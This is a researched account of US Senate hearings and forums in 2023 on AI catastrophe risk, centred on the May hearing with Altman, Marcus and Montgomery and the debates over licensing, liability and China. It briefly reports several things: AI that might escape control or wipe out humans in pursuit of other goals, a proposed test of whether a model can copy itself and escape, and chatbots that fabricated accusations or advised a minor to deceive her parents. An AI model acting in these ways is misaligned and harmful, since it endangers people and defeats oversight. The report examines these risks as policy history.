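# How US senators responded to warnings of AI catastrophe in the hearings and forums of 2023

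## The warnings of spring 2023 and how the Senate takes testimony

In 2023 executives and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) told the United States Senate that advanced AI could cause mass death, a permanent loss of human control or the extinction of humanity. Some gave these warnings in public committee hearings, and others in the AI Insight Forums, nine closed meetings that Senator Chuck Schumer of New York, the majority leader, held with three colleagues between September and December. Some senators wanted the government to license developers, some wanted injured people to be able to sue them, and many warned against letting China take the lead, often in the same session.

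The public had known the technology for only a few months. The San Francisco company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. It runs on a large language model, a program that learns from enormous amounts of text to predict which words come next, and which OpenAI then trained further to answer questions and follow instructions. A stronger model, GPT-4, followed on 14 March 2023. At a Judiciary subcommittee hearing on 16 May, printed as *Oversight of A.I.* (Senate Judiciary Committee, 2024), the Missouri Republican Josh Hawley said that nobody could have held such a hearing a year earlier, because the technology "had not burst into public consciousness".

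### The letter and the statement

Later in March, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. Its signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop. They also asked governments to set up, among other things, new regulatory authorities for AI and liability for the harm it causes. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed, as did two computer scientists who later testified to senators, Stuart Russell of Berkeley and Yoshua Bengio of Montreal. Bengio's institute, Mila, announced his signature in *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories* (2023). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and another signatory, told the Senate Judiciary Committee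 that about 27,000 people had signed, and that they wanted to halt only the next generation of very large models, not AI research in general.

No laboratory paused its work in response. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained that the letter lacked "technical nuance about where we need the pause", according to Fortune's *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers* (2023). On 16 May, the Democratic senators Richard Blumenthal and Cory Booker also rejected the idea of a pause.

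Altman did sign the next warning. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published its *Statement on AI Risk* (2023), a single sentence of 22 words. Its signatories called reducing the risk of extinction from AI "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Roose (2023), in *A.I. Poses 'Risk of Extinction,' Industry Leaders Warn*, counted more than 350 of them, including top executives of three leading laboratories, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The Center kept the text short so that people who disagreed about much else could jointly voice their most severe worry. But the statement was so short that, unlike the March letter, it made no demand, which left senators who agreed with it nothing to vote on.

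Several signatories also spoke to senators. Altman had testified two weeks before the statement appeared. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, testified on 25 July beside Bengio and Russell. Bill Gates, Tristan Harris of the Center for Humane Technology, the MIT physicist Max Tegmark and Anthropic's co-founder Jared Kaplan spoke at the forums. The Decoder's *Existential risk* listed two other prominent witnesses among those who had not signed, Marcus and Yann LeCun, chief AI scientist at Meta, who addressed the Senate Intelligence Committee in September. The leading names on the Center for AI Safety's list include one member of Congress, Representative Ted Lieu of California.

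### Hearings and forums

Witnesses can testify at a Senate hearing only if a committee invites them, normally in a letter from its chair. Staff look for candidates and often interview them first. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings: Arranging Witnesses* (2026), committees generally try to include a range of views, but they may invite only one side, and may include a celebrity to attract the press. Members of the minority party can insist on a day for their own witnesses, but they seldom invoke this rule because the two parties usually agree on the list. Testimony about AI catastrophe therefore entered the record partly because committee chairs wanted it there.

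Witnesses send in a written statement beforehand and summarise it aloud. Under the Judiciary Committee's rules for 2023 and 2024, printed in the Congressional Record (2023), the statement is due at least 24 hours before the hearing, or 48 hours if the committee has given two weeks' notice. One senator is enough to take sworn testimony. Any member of the full committee may sit in with a subcommittee. Lindsey Graham, Dick Durbin, Peter Welch and Booker were therefore able to question Altman on 16 May, although they did not belong to the subcommittee that had invited him.

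Most Senate committees rarely require witnesses to testify under oath when the subject is legislation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Committee Hearings: Witness Testimony* (2026). The Judiciary Committee customarily swears in its witnesses, but the oath does not apply to the senators.

Senators ask questions in timed rounds, commonly five minutes each, though on 16 May each senator had seven. These limits affect what the transcript contains. Graham, having used most of his time on other subjects, gave Altman one minute to explain how AI could change warfare. Senators can also send further questions in writing, as did Thom Tillis, whom the transcript does not list as present on 16 May. The committee then prints all of this material together. In the volume for that hearing, the discussion ends before page 57, and the appended letters and reports run past page 1,480.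 A single report from an advocacy group takes up most of those appended pages.

Schumer ran the AI Insight Forums with the Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds and the Democrat Martin Heinrich. Because no committee convened them, committee rules on notice, oaths and transcripts did not apply. A notice that Axios' *Scoop* (2023) obtained described the format as "a dialogue between experts". Other senators could attend the first forum, on 13 September, but could not speak or ask questions. Only the four organisers questioned the morning panel, according to Axios' *Tech CEOs descend on Washington for AI forum* (2023), and the forum was closed to the press and public. The format loosened afterwards. Washington Examiner's *Schumer insight forums address workforce and high-risk industries* reports that experts at the third and fourth forums answered questions from attendees. There is no public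 transcript against which to check the surviving evidence, which consists of guests' written statements, Schumer's published remarks and what participants told reporters. Tech Policy Press' *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker* collects much of it.

Democrats controlled the Senate in 2023, and Republicans controlled the House. The Democratic caucus had 51 senators and the Republicans had 49. In a vote on 28 February, three members of the Democratic caucus and one Republican were absent, and the Vice President broke a 48 to 48 tie (Congressional Record). Democrats and their allies chaired the Senate's committees, while a Republican, Frank Lucas of Oklahoma, chaired the House's June hearing on AI (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). A bill has to pass both chambers, and most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to get past a filibuster, so no AI law could pass on one party's votes alone. This is one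 reason the year's proposals so often came from a Democrat and a Republican together.

### What a question, a remark or a bill can show

A senator's question is weak evidence of what the senator believes. The Congressional Research Service explains that staff often draft the questions, and that a question may be meant to clarify a point or to put something on the record. On 16 May John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked the witnesses to assume that a "berserk wing" of the AI community could use the technology "to kill all of us". He offered this as a hypothesis, alongside another in which an ignorant Congress damages the technology by regulating it, and the transcript does not show how likely he thought either one was. The question does show that he had encountered the idea and thought it worth part of his seven minutes. Not asking about extinction is even weaker evidence, since a senator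 who spends the whole round on election fraud may or may not also worry about extinction.

Remarks to the press are more deliberate, since the senator chooses the words and the audience, but they don't commit anyone to a particular rule. After a closed forum, they are also one participant's version of events. When the first forum ended, Schumer reported agreement that government should play a role in regulating AI, according to Akin Gump's *Senate Holds First Closed-Door AI Forum* (2023). Supporters and opponents of licensing could both endorse a statement that broad.

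The sponsor of a bill has to decide whom to regulate, who will do the regulating and what happens to offenders. A bill is therefore the best evidence of the mechanism a senator was ready to defend, but it is poor evidence of motive, because a senator might want licences for powerful models out of fear of extinction or of faked campaign advertisements. Any senator can introduce a bill, and most bills never reach a vote, so a committee vote counts for more. In the Judiciary Committee a bill advances only if a majority of the members are present and most of those present support it. Several proposals of 2023 were "frameworks", outlines without statutory text, whose sponsors had not yet had to settle the hard definitions, such as which models a rule would cover.

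### Licensing, liability and Section 230

On 16 May, Graham gave familiar examples for most of the legal terms. Under licensing, a developer needs the government's permission before building or releasing certain AI systems, and the government can withdraw that permission. Graham compared this to nuclear power plants, which nobody may build without a license from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission.

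Liability is legal responsibility to pay for harm, and courts decide it after the harm has happened. Graham observed that if a ladder fails, the buyer can sue the people who made it, and that ladders also have to meet standards. A legislature can therefore use both methods on one product. But they are not interchangeable for the dangers described in catastrophe testimony. A regulator can refuse a licence before anyone is hurt, whereas a lawsuit requires a survivor and a functioning court. Liability can therefore reduce the risk of extinction only by making companies more careful in advance.

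A private right of action is a statutory right that lets people who have been harmed sue without waiting for a regulator. Many federal laws lack one, so victims can only complain to an agency and hope that it acts. Hawley proposed such a right for AI, which would let a person sue a company whose chatbot had given them false medical information. Ordinary negligence and product law, most of it state law, already allows some suits of this kind, but Hawley wanted federal law to guarantee that people could bring them.

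Section 230, enacted in 1996, protects online services from most suits over content supplied by others, with exceptions that include copyright. Graham compared the service to a billboard company. If someone puts a slander on the billboard, the victim can sue the slanderer but not the billboard's owner. Whether the law covers chatbots was an open question in 2023, because a chatbot composes its answers instead of displaying someone else's post. Marcus pressed this distinction before the subcommittee. Altman said OpenAI was not claiming the protection, but Marcus still thought the law was unsettled, and Hawley wanted Congress to settle it by statute.

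### The social media precedent

Senators of both parties treated Section 230 as part of a larger failure to regulate online platforms. Durbin, the Illinois Democrat who chaired the Judiciary Committee, recalled that the government had decided to stay out of a new industry's way. The results, he said, were child exploitation, cyberbullying and online drug sales. The week before the AI hearing, his committee had unanimously approved four bills on the online abuse of children, a problem he said had been neglected for almost two decades. Graham described a mother who complains to a company three times that its app is being used to bully her child, gets no answer, loses the child to suicide and then finds that she cannot sue. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, pointed out that the country had no national privacy law. Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, said Congress had "demonstrably failed"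 to regulate the platforms.

The parties could share this complaint because it was largely about their own institution. Durbin remarked that the Senate was built to slow things down. Welch, a Vermont Democrat who had also served in the House, had concluded that Congress could not keep up with technology and needed a specialised agency. Hawley distrusted agencies and preferred the courts. Senators could therefore cite the same precedent in support of either licensing or liability, and their agreement that Congress had been too slow did little to settle what it should do.

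It was also unclear how well the comparison with social media fitted. Altman told Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat worried about false election information, that social media was a tempting comparison but the wrong one, because ChatGPT helps a single user produce material and does not broadcast it. He conceded that the material would still spread through social media. The comparison fitted testimony about catastrophe even less well, because social media had injured identifiable people over many years, and their families could come to Washington and say so. The precedent gave senators a reason to act early, but they had learned from it to look for harms to children, privacy and elections.

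### Dates

Senate committees often worked in parallel. They held two AI hearings on 16 May, both covered in Gibson Dunn's *"Oversight of AI" and "Artificial Intelligence in Government" Hearings*, and two more on 12 September (Miller, 2023, *Transcript*). The year's main hearings, forums and proposals are listed below.

| Date in 2023 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 March | Homeland Security Committee hearing on the risks and opportunities of AI |
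| 22 March | Date of the pause letter |
| 19 April | Armed Services subcommittee hearing on military uses of AI |
| 16 May | Judiciary subcommittee hearing with Altman, Marcus and Christina Montgomery of IBM |
| 16 May | Homeland Security Committee hearing on AI in government |
| 18 May | Michael Bennet and Welch reintroduce a bill for a federal digital platform commission |
| 30 May | Extinction statement |
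| 14 June | Hawley and Blumenthal introduce a bill to deny generative AI the protection of Section 230 |
| 21 June | Schumer presents his SAFE Innovation Framework |
| 25 July | Judiciary subcommittee hearing with Amodei, Bengio and Russell |
| 8 September | Blumenthal and Hawley publish a framework that includes licensing and liability |
| 12 September | Judiciary subcommittee hearing with Microsoft, Nvidia and the law professor Woodrow Hartzog |
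| 12 September | Commerce subcommittee hearing on transparency in AI |
| 13 September | First AI Insight Forum |
| 19 September | Intelligence Committee hearing on AI and national security |
| 24 October | Second forum, on innovation |
| 1 November | Third and fourth forums, on the workforce and on high-impact uses |
| 8 November | Fifth and sixth forums, on elections and on privacy and liability |
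| 15 November | John Thune, Klobuchar and others introduce a bill on AI transparency and certification |
| 29 November | Seventh forum, on transparency and copyright |
| 6 December | Eighth and ninth forums, on doomsday scenarios and on national security |

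## The hearing of 16 May 2023 with Sam Altman, Gary Marcus and Christina Montgomery

Nine Democrats and four Republicans attended the hearing, which lasted almost three hours. Richard Blumenthal, the Connecticut Democrat in the chair, began by playing a recording of remarks written by ChatGPT and spoken in a clone of his voice, made from his floor speeches. He said it would have been really frightening if the remarks had expressed support for Vladimir Putin's leadership. He listed dangers including disinformation, housing discrimination, the harassment of women and fraud by impersonation, and called the loss of huge numbers of jobs perhaps the biggest nightmare. He wanted companies to test their systems, disclose known risks and pay for harm, and he thought making them answer for their decisions could be "the most powerful tool of all".

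Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, asked whether AI would turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or like the atom bomb. He thought nobody in the room knew the answer. Durbin said experts had suggested to him that AI was a change in kind and not only in degree. Graham gave up his opening remarks to hear the witnesses sooner.

Altman said regulation would be critical as models grew more powerful, and suggested "a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of capabilities. His written request was slightly weaker. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, recommended "licensing or registration requirements", and registration would only require developers to tell the government about a model, not to get its permission. He also wanted a broad range of experts to keep the safety standards up to date, and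 policymakers to consider how licensing could work globally. The gravest danger he described in the statement was that future models might have capabilities that "could be significantly destabilizing for public safety and national security".

Christina Montgomery was IBM's chief privacy and trust officer and, according to her written *Testimony of Christina Montgomery, Chief Privacy and Trust Officer, IBM* (2023), co-chair of its AI Ethics Board. She asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI, not the technology itself. Under this "precision regulation", the law would define high-risk uses and put the strictest rules on them. Companies would have to tell people when they were dealing with a machine and, for the riskiest uses, assess how their systems might affect the public, including through bias.

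Marcus compared AI systems to "bulls in a china shop". He said one chatbot had accused a law professor of sexual harassment and cited a Washington Post article that did not exist. Another had told a user posing as a 13-year-old girl how to lie to her parents about a trip with a 31-year-old man. He wanted independent scientists to examine such systems before release, and perhaps an international body for AI safety modelled on CERN, the European particle physics laboratory.

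### Altman's worst fear

None of the witnesses had mentioned human extinction when the questions began. Blumenthal brought it up, apparently without meaning to, when he quoted Altman calling superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". He told Altman, "You may have had in mind the effect on jobs". He said that effect was his own biggest nightmare in the long term, and asked what Altman's was.

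Altman had written the line in a 2015 blog post, *Machine intelligence, part 1*, which has nothing to do with employment. He argued that a superhuman machine would not need to be evil to kill everyone. It might not care about people and wipe them out in pursuit of some other goal, since most goals could make use of resources that humans now use. He compared this to people washing their hands without wishing bacteria any harm. He thought an engineered virus was more certain to appear, but unlikely to destroy every human being the way a superhuman machine could.

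Altman did not correct the senator and talked about employment. He said GPT-4 was "a tool, not a creature", and was good at tasks, not whole jobs. He said it would automate some jobs entirely, but he was optimistic about the ones that would replace them. Montgomery described IBM's training courses. Marcus, who spoke last, expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across nearly all mental tasks, to replace a large fraction of human jobs, perhaps in 50 years. He added that he did not believe employment was Altman's worst fear, and that Altman "never told us what his worst fear actually is".

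Blumenthal let Altman respond. Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would cause significant harm to the world. He thought this could happen in many ways, but he did not describe any of them. He said that "if this technology goes wrong, it can go quite wrong". Blumenthal thanked him and said he hoped the rest of the industry would follow Altman's example by coming to talk to Congress, and the next senator turned to elections.

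Blumenthal offered his reading of the quotation as a guess, and Altman twice had the chance to correct it. Altman was more explicit outside the hearing. Six days later, OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), which he wrote with Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, referred to "the possibility of existential risk" and proposed an international authority whose main concern should be to reduce it. Eight days after that, he signed the statement on extinction. His reasons for speaking more vaguely under oath are unknown. Senators heard the head of the best-known AI company warn of a danger he did not specify, so each of them could take it to be whatever already worried them.

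### From elections to an agency

Hawley had read a paper in which researchers at MIT and Google found that a language model could predict a group's answers to opinion surveys from the media the group consumed. He asked what a campaign or a foreign government might do with such predictions. Altman called the ability of models to manipulate and persuade one of his areas of greatest concern. Marcus thought the danger was greater than Hawley had suggested, because a chatbot might change its users' opinions without anyone intending it.

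Durbin said he could not recall large companies pleading with senators to regulate them before, and he summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". He quoted Altman's phrase about things going quite wrong and doubted that Congress could respond quickly and expertly enough. When he asked which existing agency could, Marcus said several could do part of the work, but the country probably needed a new Cabinet-level organisation. Durbin pointed out that an American agency would have no power over AI from abroad. Altman replied that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, was a precedent for a global body. He thought the United States could set international standards because few suppliers make the chips that large models need and the country had considerable power over the companies involved.

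The next two rounds of questions covered creative work, news and elections. Marsha Blackburn had asked ChatGPT for a song in the style of Garth Brooks and received a version of his "Simple Man". She pressed Altman to promise that OpenAI would not train models on musicians' work without their consent. He said creators should have control and should benefit, but did not promise this. Amy Klobuchar's staff had asked ChatGPT to draft a tweet about long lines at a polling place in Bloomington, Minnesota, and it had directed voters to a made-up address. Klobuchar also worried that local newspapers would suffer if AI companies used their reporting without paying.

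### Graham's licence and IBM's objection

Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, began by asking Altman whether a person harmed by his tool could sue him. Altman said the question was beyond his legal expertise, but that people had sued OpenAI before, mostly over frivolous things. Graham then named statutes, courts and agencies as time-tested ways of protecting consumers. He compared AI to nuclear power, because nuclear science had produced the bomb but might also help against climate change. He wanted "an agency that is more nimble and smarter than Congress", which he said should be easy to create. It would issue and revoke licences, which would give companies a strong reason to behave because they could lose their whole business.

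Altman and Marcus agreed to both the agency and the licence. Montgomery did not want a new agency and said only that some tools might need a licence. Graham told her he could not understand how anyone could reject an agency for "the most transformative technology maybe ever".

Montgomery gave her reasons to the next questioner, Chris Coons. Regulators already had authority over areas such as credit and hiring, and waiting for a new body might delay action on current harms. Coons replied that those regulators lacked money and many of the legal powers they needed, and she agreed. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii had a different objection. She did not see how a law could sort AI by its uses when the same tool can write a joke or help someone commit election fraud.

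Montgomery's approach is also weak against the danger in Altman's old blog post. A rule about uses applies when somebody chooses to use a system for a purpose, such as screening job applicants. If a model harmed people while pursuing a goal nobody had chosen, there would be no forbidden use to punish. No senator made this point. Montgomery had softened by the time Cory Booker questioned her. He noted that several federal agencies regulate cars and asked whether she could imagine a need for one specifically for AI, and she answered "Oh, absolutely". When he pressed her for the record, though, she spoke of Congress having the skills and resources to regulate uses and understand emerging risks, which an existing agency could also provide.

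### Kennedy's hypothesis

John Kennedy was the only senator at the hearing who referred directly, in his own words, to everyone dying. He asked the witnesses to assume that Congress was ignorant about AI and that a "berserk wing" of the AI community might, intentionally or not, kill everybody and "hurt us the entire time that we are dying". He then asked each of them what two or three rules they would make as king or queen for a day.

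Montgomery spoke of transparency and governance until Kennedy cut in with "Governance by whom?" and "Which rules?" He took her to mean that Congress should first pass a law permitting some uses of AI and forbidding others. Marcus proposed a safety review, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, before any system reached 100 million people. He also proposed an agency that could recall products already on the market, and public money for research into making AI safe. Kennedy called the safety review "a good one" but was not sure he agreed with it.

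Altman gave his fullest proposal of the day in reply:

- A new agency would license any effort above a certain scale of capabilities, and could withdraw the licence.
- Models would have to pass set tests for dangerous capabilities before release. One such test checks whether a model can copy itself and escape from the computers that hold it.
- Independent auditors, working for neither the company nor the agency, would check that models met the standards.

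Altman explicitly tied the tests to Kennedy's hypothesis about the berserk wing. This was the only time that day that a senator raised the prospect of everyone dying and a witness answered with a specific measure against it. Altman had proposed much of his answer in 2015. *Machine intelligence, part 2* asked for a new agency to which companies would periodically show what their systems could do. It suggested that, past a certain checkpoint, developers might have to work on computers with no network connection, submit code to outside reviewers and get human approval for each step by which a program improved itself. Altman was not very optimistic at the time that this would stop anything except accidents.

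Kennedy did not ask further about the tests during the hearing. He asked whether Altman was qualified to run the agency, and Altman replied, "I love my current job." Kennedy then asked whether he made a lot of money. When Altman said he had no equity in OpenAI, Kennedy told him he needed a lawyer or an agent. It is hard to tell from this exchange how seriously Kennedy took his own hypothesis, but he had asked for the safety information in writing, and he later followed up.

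### Which models would need a licence

Hirono said she could not imagine a licensing scheme for something as vast as AI. She noted that AI had produced a convincing song in the style of the band BTS, and a speech in her own style about the Supreme Court's abortion ruling that was good enough to make her wonder why she needed her staff. When Altman suggested requiring creators to label generated images, she replied that this did not need a licensing scheme. He agreed, and said licences were meant for the approach to AGI, which might take a long time, rather than for what models could do in 2023. Hirono accepted this and spoke of "major harms" that AGI might cause, but did not say what they were.

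Durbin had remarked on how odd it was for a company to ask for its own regulation. Altman's answer makes the request less odd, because it implies that the licence would have placed no immediate burden on ChatGPT or GPT-4. The following week, OpenAI similarly wrote that the risks of existing systems were comparable to those of other internet technologies, and that models below a high threshold should not need licences or audits. The proposal would still have burdened OpenAI somewhat, because the leading companies would have been the first to cross the threshold.

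Alex Padilla of California asked whether the companies had neglected languages other than English, as social media firms had. Jon Ossoff of Georgia then asked Altman to define what a law would regulate. Altman said the easiest line to draw was the amount of computing that goes into a model. He said regulators would have to lower the limit as programmers found more efficient methods, because a dangerous model would then need less computing. He preferred a line based on what a model could do, which he thought would be harder to draw but more accurate. Open-source projects, start-ups and individual researchers would mostly stay below it, he said.

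Ossoff pressed Altman to name specific capabilities that should require a licence. Speaking off the cuff, Altman offered two: the ability to help create new biological agents, and the ability to influence a person's behaviour or beliefs. The second is very broad. Earlier that morning, Marcus had cited an unpublished study in which opinionated language models changed their users' views. If that finding holds, models of 2023 already met Altman's second criterion, although he had just told Hirono that he did not want licences for them. Ossoff did not raise the conflict. He went on to ask about police searches based on an AI's predictions, privacy, and children, warning Altman that senators would look "very harshly" on technology that harmed children.

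### How a regulator might fail

Booker worried that a few companies would own the technology. Altman expected only a few firms to build the most advanced models, and saw some benefit in having fewer companies to watch. Marcus saw a risk of oligarchy, with a handful of companies shaping people's beliefs through data that outsiders could not inspect. Booker had also said there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle, and Marcus told him there were "more genies yet to come", such as machines that could improve themselves.

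Peter Welch favoured an independent commission like those Congress had created when railroads mistreated farmers and when Wall Street had no rules. Two days after the hearing, he and Michael Bennet reintroduced their bill for one. He wanted it to cover both social media and AI, and to deal with privacy, bias, intellectual property and disinformation. He considered disinformation in many ways the biggest threat, because it damaged the country's capacity to govern itself. His commission would regulate an existing industry, unlike the agency Altman proposed, which would license a few models that had not yet been built.

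Welch asked what could go wrong with such a body. Altman said it might slow American companies down or crush small ones. Marcus warned of regulatory capture, in which the industry comes to control its regulator. He said large companies would help write rules that did little except keep smaller competitors out. Montgomery feared that companies would meanwhile escape responsibility for harm they were already doing.

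Blumenthal, who had been Connecticut's attorney general for 20 years and a federal prosecutor before that, opened the second round with his own doubts about a new agency. He told the witnesses that Congress could create ten new agencies, but unless they had money and scientific expertise, the companies' scientists would "run circles around them". He said he could think of five failures for every regulatory success, and he included the Food and Drug Administration and the IAEA, which the witnesses had held up as models. He did not reject the idea of an agency, but he wanted senators to decide what powers and staff it would need before they took credit for proposing it.

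### The long-term risk at the end

Well into the hearing's third hour, Blumenthal asked which uses of AI deserved a ban or especially strict rules. Marcus mentioned medical and psychiatric advice, and programs that could order equipment or chemicals over the internet. He then said that "we've hardly talked at all about long-term risk". He did not think AI had reached that point yet, but he said somebody would have to plan for machines with "a larger footprint on the world".

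Blumenthal replied by talking about bad actors who manipulate people. A few minutes later Altman tried again. He thought it was appropriate that they had spent most of the time on current risks, but said that more capable systems were "maybe not super far" away and that senators should also discuss how to confront them. This time Blumenthal agreed. He said he had talked to Altman privately and that the increased danger from more capable AI "certainly may be closer than a lot of people appreciate".

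This remark is a reason not to judge Blumenthal only by his guess about jobs, since he evidently knew that Altman feared something larger. Neither man said what it was, and the subject lasted only a few exchanges. Marcus twice did more than Altman to bring it up, although he did not sign the extinction statement two weeks later. He also said that, sitting beside Altman, he could see a sincerity about those fears that did not come across on television.

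### Nobody defends a pause

Hawley began his question about the open letter and its six-month pause by reading out a list of harms he had compiled during the hearing: lost jobs, lost privacy, manipulation of behaviour and opinions, and damage to free elections. He did not mention that the letter's signatories also feared losing control of AI.

Marcus had signed the open letter calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, but "spiritually, not literally". He wanted to halt the release of systems to 100 million people or more until somebody had shown that they were safe. Altman said that OpenAI had waited more than six months before releasing GPT-4, was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. He objected to a pause of fixed length because nobody had said what would happen when it ended. He argued that audits and safety standards should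 determine when a company stopped, and he expected that OpenAI would one day find something it did not understand and need to stop. Montgomery doubted that a pause was practical. Hawley asked whether a pause would help people develop safety standards, but he never said that he favoured one.

Blumenthal and Booker rejected the letter's call for a pause. Blumenthal said that the world would not wait and that America's adversaries were moving ahead. He wanted safeguards but not "a flat stop sign". Booker said that no institution could enforce a pause, so "Nobody's pausing". His objection was weaker than it sounded, because the letter's signatories had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories refused, and Booker belonged to a legislature that could have created an enforcer. But an American enforcer could not have bound laboratories abroad, so Blumenthal's objection about adversaries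 still stands. Both senators argued that a pause would not work, and neither said that the danger was too small to justify one. Marcus conceded that a pause was unrealistic. Neither senator responded when he repeated that Congress could let research continue and still limit the scale at which companies released new systems.

### Hawley's alternative

Hawley responded to Montgomery's doubt about practicality. He did not trust a new agency, because agencies "usually get captured by the interests that they're supposed to regulate", which he said had been the country's history for 100 years. "Why don't we just let people sue you?" he asked. He wanted a broad private right of action that would allow both individual suits and class actions, and would cover false medical advice and false election information.

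Altman was puzzled and asked whether people couldn't already sue. When Hawley explained that he wanted a federal guarantee, Altman said that clearer rules on AI and consumer protection would "definitely" be good.

Marcus opposed the idea as a substitute for regulation. It would make lawyers rich, he said, and it would be too slow.

When Marcus said lawsuits would be slow, Hawley asked, "Wait, you think it'd be slower than Congress?" Marcus said yes, in some ways, since a case can take a decade or more. Hawley replied that a company changes its conduct before the verdict, and asked how IBM would like to face a $100 billion suit. Marcus then raised the problem that a foreign or domestic group might release billions of false messages, each doing a little damage to the public but none harming any one person enough to make a good case. He still accepted lawsuits as one tool among several.

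Hawley's complaint about capture was fair, because the head of the leading company had proposed the regulator at the same hearing and offered to recommend people to run it. Marcus had named the same danger to Welch, but he wanted to address it by including independent scientists in the process. Lawsuits have the advantage that no company can choose who brings them. But plaintiffs face the same problem Blumenthal saw in agencies, since they also have to understand the technology better than the company's scientists do, or hire someone who does.

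Blumenthal treated licensing and lawsuits as compatible. He said Montgomery's idea of a duty of care fitted a right to sue, and she agreed, adding that a company that discriminates in lending or hiring is already responsible even if it relied on an AI tool. In September Blumenthal and Hawley combined licensing and lawsuits in a single framework, but at the May hearing Hawley had presented them as a choice. *Hawley Co-Chairs A.I. Judiciary Subcommittee Hearing* (2023), a press release Senator Josh Hawley's office issued the same day as the hearing, covers elections, privacy, manipulation and the right to sue, but does not mention extinction or a pause.

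### What they said about China

Several speakers mentioned China or unnamed rivals, for different reasons. Graham used China to cast doubt on a world regulator, telling Altman that they would never quite get this right without dealing with "the China part of it". Altman replied that a world organisation might not be necessary, but that some controls would need to have global effect. Coons said the Chinese government insisted that AI reinforce the core values of the Communist Party, whereas he wanted AI that strengthened open societies and democracy. He asked Marcus which international body could bring countries together, and suggested the United Nations' climate panel as a model because it had given governments a shared account of the facts even when they disagreed about what to do.

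When Altman said that America had to keep leading, Welch agreed and took it as an argument for an American agency. He thought good rules at home would be more effective than starting with international talks. Welch did not name China, but Altman then warned that a regulator might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". Altman put this first among the dangers of an agency, though he still wanted one.

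In 2015, Altman dismissed the worry about foreign competition, writing that a little regulation was unlikely to overcome American companies' huge head start and density of talent. Miller reports that by May 2025 he was urging senators to take a hands-off approach. At the 2023 hearing, he and the senators took positions between these two. Blumenthal cited foreign competition as an argument against a pause in AI development, but nobody at the hearing used it to oppose licensing.

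### The harms senators raised

The table below lists the harms that senators said AI was causing or might cause. It covers only what they said aloud, and leaves out harms they blamed on social media alone or simply repeated from a witness. A senator can appear in several rows, and a single mention counts as much as a whole round of questions.

| Harm | Senators | Number |
|---|---|---|
| False political information, or manipulation of voters and opinion | Blumenthal, Hawley, Klobuchar, Coons, Hirono, Welch | 6 |
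| Loss of privacy | Blumenthal, Hawley, Blackburn, Ossoff, Welch | 5 |
| Bias or unequal treatment | Blumenthal, Padilla, Booker, Welch | 4 |
| Impersonation, faked voices and images | Blumenthal, Klobuchar, Coons, Hirono | 4 |
| Lost jobs or economic upheaval | Blumenthal, Hawley, Welch | 3 |
| Use of creative work or news without consent or payment | Blackburn, Klobuchar, Welch | 3 |
| Wrong medical or other factual information | Blumenthal, Hawley, Coons | 3 |
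| Concentration of corporate power | Blumenthal, Booker | 2 |
| Military use or threats to national security | Blumenthal, Graham | 2 |
| Death of everyone | Kennedy, as a hypothesis | 1 |

A few other harms were each raised by only one senator, such as Ossoff's concerns about children and policing. The table omits Durbin because the specific injuries he described came from social media. The last row omits Blumenthal because he took Altman's sentence to be about jobs. A looser rule would add him there, and might add Hirono for mentioning unspecified major harms from AGI, but the row would still be short.

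How often senators mentioned a danger shows whether they had examples of it, not how much they feared it. Several had tried ChatGPT or had staff try it, and had come away with a forged speech, a copied song or a false address. Nobody had a comparable example of humans losing control of AI. Blackburn spent most of her round on music, while Graham's only military question took seconds, although it concerned killing people. He asked whether a drone could use AI to select its own target, and Altman said that it could and that nobody should allow it.

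### The written questions

None of the senators who sent Altman written questions after the hearing asked about extinction. Thom Tillis asked about copyright, and Blumenthal about paying the people whose work trains AI. Durbin asked about children's mental health, regulation and liability. Kennedy came closest when he asked for lists of OpenAI's tests for dangerous capabilities and of the tests that every model must pass before release.

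Altman did not have the second list. In *Questions for the Record*, dated 22 June, Altman (2023) enclosed OpenAI's published account of how it had tested GPT-4 and described a process that varied from model to model. A safety board reviewed models likely to be much more capable than earlier ones. For some risks OpenAI set a numerical target, such as the share of harmful requests a model must refuse. For others its staff judged whether their understanding of the risk had "converged" to a stable point. That may have been a sensible way to run a company, but a regulator that refused a licence on such a basis would face a good deal of argument. By contrast, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Graham took as his example, can compare a reactor with written engineering standards.

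Altman told Durbin that AI companies, the businesses that build on their models and the users should each be liable for the choices they control. He said that companies would restrict what their models could say if the law were too strict, and would profit at society's expense if it were too lax. In his view, a court should consider whether the developer had built reasonable safeguards and whether the user had tried to get around them.

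Altman repeated his support for licensing "future generations of the most highly capable foundation models", and compared it with the licences required in aviation, banking and drug manufacturing. He wrote that how to define those models precisely was still an open question, five weeks after Ossoff had asked him to define them.

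## The hearing of 25 July 2023 with Dario Amodei, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell

Ten weeks after Altman's appearance, the same subcommittee heard three witnesses who had all signed the statement on extinction. Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell had also signed the pause letter. Dario Amodei, of Anthropic, had earlier worked at OpenAI. Senators Blumenthal, Klobuchar, Ossoff, Hawley and Blackburn attended. The Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript records no words from Ossoff, so he did not follow up his May questions about which models a law should cover.

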